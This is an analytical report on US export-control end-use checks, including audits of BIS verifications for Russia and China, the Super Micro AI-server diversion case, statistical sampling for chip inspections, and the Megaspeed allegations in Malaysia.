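In one case, a company supposedly in Hong Kong did not answer BIS's request for a check and had no premises there. The inspector recommended it for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors attributed to staff turnover. BIS was generally willing to use the list. Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official, told senators that the bureau had added 63 parties to it in 2023.

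The auditors had reported similar faults six years earlier. In fiscal years 2015–2017, specialists also used their own methods, with search periods ranging from one month to three years. For the five BIS targeting criteria the auditors tested, the reason recorded for a check matched the criterion at most 66% of the time. Only 10 of 39 Sentinel teams submitted their trip reports within the required 30 days, and the results of two trips reached the case system 463 days after the trips ended. Supervisors had left 27 checks open, two of them since fiscal year 2012.

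BIS generally agreed with the 2020 recommendations and promised standard procedures. The guides it produced explained how to enter a check in the case system, but they gave too little detail to help a specialist choose a high-risk shipment and did not require anyone to record how they chose. The surge of work after the invasion can explain some of the late follow-up, but not the lack of a common method, which was already a problem before then.

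### What an 80% favorable rate means

BIS rated 80% of the 676 checks favorable, but the share of all foreign buyers that follow the export rules could be higher or lower. To estimate that share, BIS would need to visit a random sample of buyers, or at least know how likely each buyer was to be chosen. The specialists chose companies that looked suspicious to them, which should make the results worse than those for buyers in general. If they overlooked the most dangerous buyers, the results would look better than they should. Nobody can work out which effect is larger, because the specialists used different methods and did not record them.

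The violation rate is uncertain even for the companies that BIS visited. Violations occurred in 5.6% of the 676 checks if none of the 94 unverified checks involved one, and in 19.5% if all of them did. Both figures assume that every favorable rating was correct, but a favorable rating means only that the inspector found nothing wrong, usually on a visit the company was expecting. The auditors looked at the evidence behind 25 of the 544 favorable ratings.

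Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. The share of checks with unfavorable results rose from 1% (two of 174) in fiscal year 2022 to 7% (36 of 502) in 2023. More companies may have been supplying Russia, specialists may have become better at finding them, or inspectors may have learned what to look for.

In its reply to the auditors, BIS argued that the same results showed its checks were effective, because almost 20% were "non-favorable". The auditors' summary of the reply changed this to nearly 20% "unfavorable", although fewer than 6% of the checks received that rating. The checks did find violations, which gives BIS's argument some support, but the figure is weak evidence of good targeting. Kurland told the Senate investigators that on average about 25% of all BIS checks end as unfavorable or unverified, so the Russia checks found problems somewhat less often than usual.

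Comparison with the State Department does not settle the matter either. Just under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 under its own monitoring program were unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. But that program covers defense exports under different rules, and a higher unfavorable rate could mean better targeting or worse buyers.

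BIS could choose a small share of its checks at random as a baseline. If targeted checks found violations much more often than random ones, that would be evidence that its specialists were choosing well. Random checks would leave fewer visits for suspicious companies, but a few dozen a year might be enough for a rough comparison.

### The recommendations and BIS's reply

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General made six recommendations, none of which calls for random checks. BIS agreed with four.

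| Recommendation | BIS's response |
|---|---|
| 1. Write policy on how to choose targets, what to document and what supervisors must review | Agreed |
| 2. Train specialists and supervisors in the new procedures | Agreed |
| 3. Study the cost of replacing manual work with automated tools | Disagreed |
| 4. Introduce systematic targeting, with red flags and trend reports | Agreed |
| 5. Make sure supervisors confirm follow-up before closing a check | Agreed |
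| 6. Assess how many high-risk shipments BIS should check | Disagreed |

BIS called the cost study redundant because it was already working on automated tools, subject to funding. The auditors accepted this and counted the third recommendation as implemented, which was generous because BIS did not yet have all the money. In 2024, BIS officials had told the Senate investigators that new systems and the staff to run them would cost about $100 million over four years.

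Automation will also produce false alarms. For the 2020 audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General compared the names on three BIS lists of restricted or suspect parties with export declarations and found more than 1,300 possible matches. BIS examined 40 of them. In 39, the addresses differed and BIS took no further action. The other was a possible violation that BIS already knew about. A different address does not prove that it is a different company, because a smuggler can easily use another address. Someone still has to examine such matches, and better software would mainly give specialists more time to do it.

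The dispute over the sixth recommendation is more serious. BIS argued that the right number of checks depends on the administration's changing priorities and on where BIS officers can go, and that an arbitrary target would push staff to rush. That concern has some basis, since Sentinel teams already make 25 to 30 checks a week, or five or six per working day. But the auditors had asked BIS to assess how many checks it needs, not to set a quota, and BIS already sets annual targets for checks in its performance plan. The auditors asked BIS to reconsider, partly because Congress had just provided money for more officers. BIS cannot say how many officers it needs until it has estimated how many checks they should make.

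BIS had a better answer to another of the auditors' criticisms, that it checked less than 1% of the items exported each year. It pointed out that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction, and that many others, such as farm products, pose no comparable risk. A more useful measure would be the share of high-priority goods that BIS checked in countries where diversion to Russia was likely. Neither the auditors nor BIS provided this figure.

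BIS also cited its limited staff and travel money. According to GAO, its funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and 60% of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, partly to enforce the Russia controls. BIS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that its budget for core export control work had stayed about level since 2010 after inflation. Both can be true because GAO's total includes a new office for technology supply chains. A shortage of money can explain why BIS made few visits and kept old software, but it explains less well why specialists did not know the bureau's own targeting guide. The auditors gave BIS 60 days from May 4, 2026 to submit a plan to carry out the recommendations.

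## China and Hong Kong: what resident officers achieve

BIS has two export control officer positions in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. A June 2026 audit suggests that checks in these two places have many of the same faults as checks in places without a resident officer, so the lack of an officer may not be the main reason those other checks are weak. However, the auditors learned more about BIS's paperwork than about the visits.

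### 642 checks in five years

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed all the post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for goods sent to mainland China or Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020–2024.

| Fiscal year | Verifications approved | Exports to China and Hong Kong (millions) | Exports per verification (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 | 24,600 |
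| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 | 10,300 |
| All five years | 642 | 9.35 | 14,600 |

BIS therefore picked roughly one export in 14,600, or 0.007%, for a check. This is a share of all exports, so it does not show how often BIS checked AI chips. The auditors did not publish the number of chip shipments or the number of checks on them, and at BIS's request they blacked out some details of the goods involved. BIS looks for sensitive items when it chooses checks, so its coverage of advanced AI chips could be far higher than 0.007%. It could also be zero in some years, especially after October 2022, when new controls left few such chips that could lawfully go to China.

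The yearly totals are more useful. A Sentinel team makes 25 to 30 checks a week, so it could have made the 62 checks of fiscal year 2022 in under three weeks. That number is very low for three positions, even though the officers in Beijing and Hong Kong have other duties and have covered other countries too. The Chinese government was blocking checks on the mainland for part of this period, so a shortage of inspectors probably wasn't the main reason for the low number. The auditors counted the mainland and Hong Kong together, so their figures don't show how much of the fall in checks came from the mainland.

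### The checks that BIS left open

Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in BIS's case system months or years after approval. Nobody had carried out 23 of those 99. The goods in the 23 cases were worth $1.75 million in total, perhaps the price of half a dozen high-end AI servers.

Officers had made most of the other 76 visits, but the desk analysts had yet to rate the results and send them to a supervisor, which they are supposed to do within days. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and two for more than four years. Meanwhile, the analysts had not opened an investigative lead in five cases where one was due, and in 13 cases they had not put the Chinese parties on the internal watch list after a bad result.

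BIS management learned of the 99 open cases from the auditors. A supervisor partly blamed the software, which cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so managers have to open the records one by one. BIS does not plan to add alerts because it intends to replace the system. After the auditors raised the matter, BIS flagged the buyers in the 23 missed checks for extra scrutiny and followed up on the 13 bad results.

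The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that supervisors routinely track each verification from approval to closure, including whether the analyst has asked an officer to make the visit, and that they report open checks and unfinished follow-up to the head of enforcement. BIS agreed with both recommendations. It objected to the finding that it had not taken adequate action to enforce the controls for China and Hong Kong, because end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. That is a fair objection to the wording, and the auditors accepted that BIS has other tools, but they replied that these checks are its main way of confirming where exported goods are. BIS also blamed the previous administration, although the audited period began in October 2019, during President Trump's first term.

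Distance explains none of the late paperwork. The reason the 23 visits never took place is less clear. The recommendation about notifying officers suggests that in some cases nobody had asked the officers to go. The Chinese government may have prevented other visits, though the auditors did not discuss this.

BIS closed the remaining 543 verifications, but an officer did not necessarily see the goods each time. BIS can close a check as unverified, and the auditors published no overall breakdown of the results.

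### How the Chinese government controls access

The *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (State Council, 2024) bars companies in mainland China from accepting a foreign government's inspection, including one by an American officer, or promising to accept one, until the Ministry of Commerce consents. Anyone who receives an inspection request must report it to the ministry at once. A company that accepts an inspection without consent faces a warning and a fine of up to 3 million yuan (about $440,000), and in the worst cases the authorities can order it to suspend operations.

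The regulation took effect in December 2024, but the practice is much older. The law firm Covington (2024) traces the consent requirement to a notice the ministry issued in September 2007. GAO reported in January 2004 that the Chinese government already had its own protocols for arranging checks and limited how many BIS could make each year.

Consent can also come with restrictions. Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry sometimes gave inspectors only half a day. An inspector could count the servers in one room in that time, but might not find out who had been using them.

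The ministry may hear of a sale before BIS asks for a check. For many licensed goods worth more than $50,000, the exporter must ask the Chinese importer to obtain an end-user statement from the ministry, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *China Country Commercial Guide*. A single high-end AI server costs several times that much.

Hong Kong has been more open than the mainland. When GAO's investigators visited in September 2003, the United States could check any item there without telling the local authorities. BIS had an officer in Beijing but had not yet posted one to Hong Kong. Visiting agents therefore had freer access in Hong Kong than a resident officer had on the mainland. This evidence is more than twenty years old, and Beijing has since tightened its control over the city. The 2024 regulation generally covers the mainland and not Hong Kong, so the consent rule probably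 does not bind companies there.

Access alone did not make the checks thorough. For the same report, GAO reviewed 428 post-shipment verifications in eight countries, including China, India and Russia. Inspectors had rated 62 of them favorable without seeing the item. Over three-fourths of the 26 agents who answered a survey had no training in fields such as electronics. BIS could inspect more thoroughly when it prepared. In February 2003, a group of government engineers spent a day studying a set of chipmaking tools, then inspected them in China and confirmed that the buyer was following the license conditions. BIS could prepare the same way to inspect an AI data center.

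### The October 2022 policy

Axelrod (2023), then head of enforcement at BIS, told Congress that by October 2022 the Chinese government had not allowed an end-use check for more than two years. That is probably a slight overstatement. On October 7, 2022, BIS removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List because it had been able to verify them. It had added seven of them only that February, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. BIS normally verifies a party by completing a check, so a few checks had probably taken place that year. Still, there was a backlog, and the officers in Beijing could not clear it by themselves.

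On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its rules so it could pressure the Chinese government through the companies. *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a possible ground for putting a company on the Entity List, even if the company had done nothing wrong. BIS reasoned that when it cannot check a buyer, it cannot rule out diversion, whoever is obstructing the check.

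Under a memorandum from Axelrod, a foreign government has 60 days to make a check possible once BIS asks for one. If it does not, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a completed check, the company can go on the Entity List. A company with a clean record could therefore face the most severe restrictions in little more than four months.

Neither step is automatic. Axelrod said that BIS "may" list the company, and Akin Gump describes each deadline as the start of an interagency process. For the Entity List, a committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides by majority vote. Removal takes a unanimous vote, so a company listed because of its government's obstruction could have trouble getting off the list even after the ministry relents. Removal from the Unverified List is simpler because one BIS official decides.

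BIS applied the policy at once by adding 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List, including Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large memory chip maker, and several universities and research institutes. For companies already on the list, the second 60-day period began that day and ended on December 6.

### Did it work?

On December 6, Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said that the ministry had become more forthcoming, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). He would not say whether BIS had checked any particular company, and he warned that China's attitude had improved before and that this improvement might not last.

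It appears to have lasted until at least September 2024. Axelrod testified that BIS completed a record of more than 130 checks in China in fiscal year 2023, which cleared the backlog. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported that BIS took 27 Chinese parties off the Unverified List in August 2023 after completing checks on them. That month the two governments also set up a group to exchange information on export enforcement, and US officials used its first meeting to explain how they expected checks to work. In the auditors' yearly totals, approvals for China and Hong Kong also nearly quadrupled between fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

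Axelrod credited the policy with the change, but the end of China's COVID restrictions could also explain it. *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (The Star, September 2024) reported him saying that the authorities had been more helpful since the lockdowns ended. China dropped most of its restrictions in December 2022, so the two possible causes came only weeks apart. Lockdowns could well explain why few inspectors visited factories in 2020–2022, but they explain less well why the ministry was already more forthcoming by early December, as the first deadline arrived. The threat of listing probably helped, though how much is uncertain.

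BIS has carried out the second step against Russia by moving every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. Kurland told senators in January 2024 that BIS had put 31 parties in China on the Unverified List because it could not schedule timely checks. These are probably the 31 added on October 7, 2022, which fell in fiscal year 2023. If so, their listing was part of the policy's launch, not a later result of it.

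### Whether the policy still applies

BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the policy, but there is little evidence of its current status. The bureau's list of *Enforcement Policy Memoranda* still included it in May 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce guide to China, which was online in July 2026, warns that a company may be placed on either list if BIS is prevented from checking it. But the guide is undated and mentions officers in seven locations abroad, while BIS now lists nine, so that passage may be several years old.

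The threat of the Entity List has probably weakened. In July 2026, the policy news site Legis1 reported that the list had not changed for eight months and linked the freeze to the US-China trade truce reached in Busan. It expected the freeze to last at least through the fall. During the freeze, the ministry has less reason to fear the second deadline, though BIS could still use the milder Unverified List.

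### What the resident officer adds

BIS had officers in Beijing before, during and after the stoppage, and the number of checks rose when the Chinese government became more cooperative. Access therefore limited the work on the mainland more than staffing did. If BIS posts an officer to another country, it can expect quicker visits and more experienced inspectors, which would address the main faults GAO found in the firearms checks. It should not expect better targeting or follow-up, because the analysts who do that work are not at the embassy. An officer is useful only if the host government allows the visits, BIS orders enough of them and somebody acts on the results.

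Officers in China can do little about smuggled AI chips, even with good access, because the US paperwork for a diverted server lists a buyer in another country and gives BIS no Chinese address to visit. BIS has a better chance of catching the diversion where the server was first delivered, so the lack of officers in other countries still matters.

Some chips reach China lawfully. In July 2026, Kessler confirmed that Chinese firms had bought an undisclosed number of H200s, a high-end Nvidia AI chip, according to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposes the sales. The export papers for these chips should give the officers in Beijing a named buyer to visit. The officers will still need the ministry's consent for a visit, but a buyer that hopes for more chips has a reason to ask the ministry to grant it.

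## The Super Micro prosecution: an alleged deception of inspectors

An officer who reaches a server's first delivery address in time still has to tell whether the equipment there is genuine. US prosecutors allege that a smuggling ring deceived inspectors by showing them non-working replicas after the real servers had left for China. In March 2026 they charged three men connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers around Nvidia chips. One of the three has since pleaded guilty, but no court has tried the other two. The company is not a defendant.

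### The alleged route

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang ran its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the charges, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes how prosecutors say the servers reached China. Liaw and Chang allegedly had executives of a Southeast Asian firm ("Company-1") order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repackaged the servers and sent them to China without the required US license.

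The $2.5 billion usually cited in the case is the approximate value of everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice values the alleged diversion itself only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. An FBI official quoted in the department's statement refers to "hundreds of servers", which is probably too low, because $510 million would buy between 1,000 and 1,700 servers at a rough price of $300,000 to $500,000 each.

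On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment. It adds a fourth man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and alleges that the group diverted servers partly on behalf of a company called Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Megaspeed is a cloud computing company in Singapore. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Shao as the owner of a Chinese electronics firm who allegedly helped finance the purchases and coordinate the shipments. Megaspeed has said its business is legitimate and lawful.

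### Who inspected, and where

Both Super Micro and the Commerce Department inspected Company-1. Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts as the orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the March indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor.

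In August 2025, Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the machines were replicas and that one of the auditors was not on site. KEYT, a California television station, reports that that auditor received photos and videos of the servers while enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

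The Commerce Department made its own post-shipment verification visit in December 2025. The indictment accuses Sun and another broker of preparing some of the same replicas for it. In its statement, the U.S. Department of Justice calls this "an attempt to pass" the inspection but does not give the result or specify whether the inspector was an export control officer or an agent from the United States.

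The statement also doesn't name the country. BIS had a resident officer in Singapore, who may have made the visit if the warehouse was there. If it was in Malaysia, that officer was the nearest one. Megaspeed's home address doesn't establish the location, because Megaspeed may not be Company-1, and either firm could have rented a warehouse abroad. The case therefore can't show that diversion succeeded because a country had no officer.

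The Super Micro prosecution is better evidence about inspections by sellers. A separate prosecution in Taiwan shows how much the industry relies on these inspections. Focus Taiwan, an English-language news service, reports that when a customer orders more than eight of the high-end servers in that case, sales staff and technicians from Super Micro and Nvidia must inspect the site. Like a trade officer who inspects a gun importer, sales staff have conflicting duties, but more of their own income is at stake. PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* reports that the nine people charged include employees of both companies. According to EconoTimes, 74 of 130 servers allegedly reached China.

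### How the case began and where it stands

The March statement credits the FBI, BIS and the Justice Department's National Security Division with the investigation but does not explain what prompted it. Super Micro's compliance staff could have been one source of suspicion. The Commerce Department had also been investigating possible diversion by Megaspeed since 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Gulf News.

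Prosecutors filed the sealed indictment on March 17, 2026, about three months after the Commerce visit. That is quick for a case of this size, so investigators had probably started work before the visit and may have known what the inspectors would be shown. Surveillance cameras recorded the replicas being prepared, but the statement does not specify who owned the cameras or when investigators obtained the footage. This evidence does not establish whether the BIS inspection in December failed or succeeded.

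FDD called the case a major success for federal law enforcement, which is fair as far as catching suspects goes. But according to prosecutors, servers worth at least half a billion dollars had reached China ten months before anyone was charged.

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty at first, and the judge set a trial for November 2, 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars of Nvidia*. On October 8, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Sun's plea deal requires testimony if prosecutors ask for it, according to EconoTimes, and sentencing is due in September 2027.

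Sun's plea settles Sun's guilt on those counts but does not prove that Liaw or Chang took part. Liaw's lawyers can argue that a witness awaiting sentence has a reason to please the prosecution. Liaw still denies the charges. Chang is a fugitive, and Shao is believed to be in China. Super Micro says that the men deceived it and that its current senior leaders knew nothing of the scheme.

These allegations will not go before a jury soon. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027 after Super Micro received a grand jury subpoena. EconoTimes now gives his court date as May 3, 2027, so the trial may have been delayed again.

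### What a sound physical check needs

Whatever the jury decides, the allegations illustrate how any inspection of AI servers can fail. An inspector who checks only a server's appearance and label confirms very little about it.

A reliable check starts with a record of which chips should be at the site. The record should list the serial number of every server and every chip inside it, along with any later repairs and moves. It should come from the server maker and the chipmaker, because a dishonest buyer can alter its own inventory records to match whatever is in the building. An export declaration is not enough, since it normally lists quantities and values but no serial numbers.

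The inspector draws a random sample of serial numbers from that record and asks to see those chips. Every chip on the record needs the same chance of selection, and the site's staff must not learn the selection in advance. If staff choose which racks to open, they can lead the inspector to the full ones. If a selected server is in another building, the inspector has to go there or record a gap, because accepting a different server would defeat the purpose of the sample.

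The inspector then needs proof that the sampled chips are genuine and running, which is impossible to get while the servers are in sealed boxes. There are legitimate reasons to store servers for a few weeks, such as delays in building a data center, but AI hardware loses value quickly, and few companies would leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth unused for months. An inspector who finds only boxes could treat the check as incomplete and return when the servers are installed.

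Inspectors can also check the electricity supply. At ten kilowatts each, the 2,107 servers in the August count would have needed about 21 megawatts. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 had false leases to suggest that it had enough data center space, so an inspector should confirm the capacity with the landlord and the power company rather than rely on a contract from the buyer.

### Why a sample of 60 can be enough

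Inspectors don't have time to test every chip at a large site, but they rarely need to. Suppose that 5% of the chips are missing. Each serial number drawn at random then has a 95% chance of leading to a chip that is present. The chance that 60 draws in a row all do so is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The inspector therefore finds at least one gap with probability

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954,

or about 95%. The size of the site hardly matters. Sixty chips give nearly the same assurance at a site with 5,000 chips as at one with 50,000. What matters is the share that is missing.

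| Share of chips missing | Chance that a sample of 60 finds a gap | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 5 |

A sample of 60 is thus likely to detect large-scale diversion but not small thefts. At a site with 50,000 chips, the inspector would more often than not miss a 1% loss, which is still 500 chips, or more than 60 servers.

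The calculation also holds only if the inspector draws each chip separately. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, and smugglers tend to take whole servers. An inspector might save time by picking eight servers and testing all 64 chips inside them. If 5% of the servers are gone, the chance of picking at least one missing server is only 1 − 0.95^8, or 34%, because the inspector has effectively made eight draws rather than 64.

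A gap isn't proof of diversion, because operators send failed chips back for repair. If 1% of an honest company's chips are away at any time, a sample of 60 will include at least one almost half the time. The inspector has to compare each gap with the manufacturer's repair records before treating it as a sign of a violation.

### When labels can be copied

The 95% figure assumes that the inspector will notice if a sampled chip is missing. If a replica with a copied label has taken the chip's place, the serial number will match, so a check of serial numbers has no chance of detecting the swap, however large the sample. If the indictment is right, the August audit is an example, since it covered 2,107 servers, far more than a sample of 60, and still gave the wrong answer.

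More generally, let *d* be the probability that the inspector recognizes a replica on examining it. If replicas have replaced 5% of the chips, the chance that a sample of 60 exposes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05*d*)^60.

With a perfect test, *d* is 1 and the result is again 95%. If the inspector recognizes one replica in ten, the result is 26%. Improving the test can therefore help more than enlarging the sample.

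A cryptographic identity check brings *d* close to 1. During manufacture, the chipmaker gives each chip its own secret key and certifies the matching public key. The inspector's software sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the software verifies the signature with the public key. A replica has no secret key, so it cannot produce a valid signature, however good its label is. Replaying an earlier answer also fails, because the number is different each time.

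Nvidia has built keys of this kind into its data center chips since the H100. The March indictment concerns H100, H200 and B200 chips, so the real servers should have been able to pass such a test. The inspector would need to isolate each server from outside networks to be sure the answer came from the machine in the room. A short computation could then confirm that the chip runs at its normal speed.

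This kind of check requires the operator to interrupt customers' work on the sampled servers and let the inspector's software run on them, which a cautious company may refuse for security reasons. The inspectors would also need an engineer with them, and a Sentinel team on its usual schedule could not run the check at every stop. Remote checks could use the same keys without a visit, but they have problems of their own.

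Exposing the scheme that prosecutors describe would have taken far fewer than 60 tests. If nearly every server in the warehouse was a replica, an inspector who insisted on switching on one or two would almost certainly have discovered the deception.

### What a resident officer could have added

A resident officer's clearest advantage would have been speed. The Commerce visit came about seven months after the shipments of April and May 2025. An officer within a short drive or flight could have visited Company-1 soon after a delivery, perhaps before the servers were moved, and returned a month later to see whether they were still there. A visiting team can seldom make the first trip in time, let alone the second. But someone at BIS would still have had to notice the delivery and request a check.

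An unannounced visit would have left less time to prepare. But an officer cannot enter without permission, so a surprise visit would have needed the host government's help. A resident officer who had built up trust could perhaps have reduced the notice from weeks to a day. Even a day's notice might have been too much in December, because some of the replicas had allegedly been available since August.

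Local knowledge might have raised doubts about Company-1 before anyone looked at a server. A company with $2.5 billion worth of AI servers installed would have had a large data center, technicians and a very large electricity bill. Someone who knew the local industry would probably have heard of the site, or found it odd that nobody else had. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors also allege that Sun posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm when speaking to the Commerce inspectors. The officer might have exposed that by calling the firm.

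An analyst in Washington could make most of these inquiries, but would have to know whom to call and might need a translator. No officer, resident or not, could have reliably recognized a good replica by eye. Super Micro's own auditors, who should have known the company's products, allegedly failed to do so. Without a record of serial numbers and a way to test the chips, even a resident officer might have counted the same boxes and reported that everything was in order.

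## Malaysia: data centers overseen from Singapore

Malaysia has no resident export control officer, but many of its data centers are in Johor, the southern state across a narrow strait from Singapore. The officer at the US embassy in Singapore can drive there in about an hour when the border is quiet, while the trip from Kuala Lumpur would take several hours. Distance is therefore a minor obstacle. The larger ones are that the officer has a whole region to cover and cannot enter a Malaysian building without permission.

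### One officer for eight countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *ECO* page for Singapore lists the officer's region as Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand. BIS's general list of posts does not mention Indonesia or Thailand. With this region, a single position covers four of the five countries that BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of chip diversion, all except Brazil. The page is undated and probably old, since it names only Singapore and Malaysia as having strategic trade laws, although the Philippines passed one in 2015. BIS may have redrawn the region since the page was written.

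As of November 2026, Malaysia had 55 data centers in operation and had approved 117 projects in total (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). These counts are a rough guide to the inspection workload, though many of the buildings may hold no restricted chips, while one large AI site can hold tens of thousands. In fiscal year 2025, export control officers made about 1,600 checks, or just under 150 for each of the eleven positions. Visiting every operating data center in Malaysia once a year would take up more than a third of an average officer's checks, or about four-fifths if all 117 projects open. A visit to a large AI site also takes longer than an ordinary check if the inspector tests a proper sample of chips.

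### A Singaporean company with servers in Johor

The best-known allegations concern Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that also appears in the latest Super Micro indictment. Its wholly owned Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, has an office in Iskandar Puteri, Johor. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (Miti) says that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and AI chips and uses them in data centers that it rents (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). An inspector therefore needs help from both the landlord, which has the building and the electricity contract, and the tenant, which has the import papers and the customer list.

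That indictment alleges that servers were sent to China. The other allegation is that chips stayed in Malaysia but were used for a Chinese company. Tan cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, at a Johor data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL.

These allegations require different evidence. An inspector can investigate the first by trying to find every server that Megaspeed bought. For the second, the inspector would need customer contracts and network records, because all the servers would be in their racks even if the allegation were true. Before November 2026, US rules generally allowed a foreign data center to rent computing power to a Chinese company, so what the Times described may have been lawful when it happened.

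An earlier case also involved both countries. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The next month, its home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone on to Malaysia. Singapore did not know whether that was their final destination. A resident officer in Singapore could have visited the buyers within a day, but the servers would already have left.

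### Three sets of inspections

According to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

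The check shows how much a cooperative host government can help, because a company finds it harder to turn away local police than a foreign official. But the two departments did not publish the result or say which premises the agents visited. Because Singaporean officers were present, the check probably took place in Singapore. If so, the agents could question managers and read contracts but could not count servers in Johor. The statement does not mention a visit to Malaysia, though that does not rule one out.

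Accounts of what happened next differ. The two departments say that Justice took over the lead in the criminal investigation after the June check. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators, citing the consent of a senior Commerce official, and that Commerce then halted its own investigation and handed the case over. Commerce officials replied that the senior official had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says that Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

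Nvidia told reporters in October 2025 that its staff had also visited several Megaspeed sites and found a small commercial cloud business of a kind that US rules allow. By then, according to the joint statement, Nvidia had kept Megaspeed on its "no sell" list for four months. This is consistent with Nvidia's account, since a supplier can stop sales as a precaution without having found diversion. But Nvidia was checking its own past sales, so it had an interest in finding nothing wrong.

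Malaysian officials visited data centers that Speedmatrix occupied. In November 2026, Miti described these visits as routine monitoring and said it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). The ministry was working with the customs department to find out whether the companies had re-exported any of the chips they imported. Officials cannot determine this from a routine visit without the import records.

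Between them, the three inspectors had most of the information a proper check requires. Nvidia knew what it had sold, Malaysian customs knew what had entered the country, and BIS knew what US rules allowed. Nothing they have published suggests that they combined this information. On November 30, 2026, Malaysia publicly urged Nvidia to be open about Megaspeed, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed* (2026).

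### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia controls sensitive exports under its Strategic Trade Act 2010. On July 14, 2025, the trade ministry, Miti, announced that anyone who exports high-performance AI chips of US origin from Malaysia, or moves them through the country, needs a permit under the act. The ministry relied on a catch-all clause for goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. Under this clause, a company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if it knows or has reason to suspect that someone will misuse the goods. At the time, Miti was considering whether to add the chips to the list.

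The permit rule gives Malaysia an offense of its own to prosecute, which is useful even though a smuggler who repacks servers and declares them as something else will not apply for a permit. Without the rule, customs officers who found undeclared AI servers in a container bound for China might have been able to pursue only a false declaration, since Malaysian courts do not enforce US export rules.

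The rule has two gaps that matter in the Megaspeed case. It covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, but not chips that stay there, so a company needs no permit to install servers in Johor and rent them to a customer in China. It also dates only from July 2025. The catch-all clause existed before then, but lawmakers wrote it mainly to address weapons of mass destruction, and it did not clearly cover a shipment of servers to a commercial data center in China. An exporter that shipped chips out of Malaysia in 2024 may therefore have broken US law without breaking Malaysian law.

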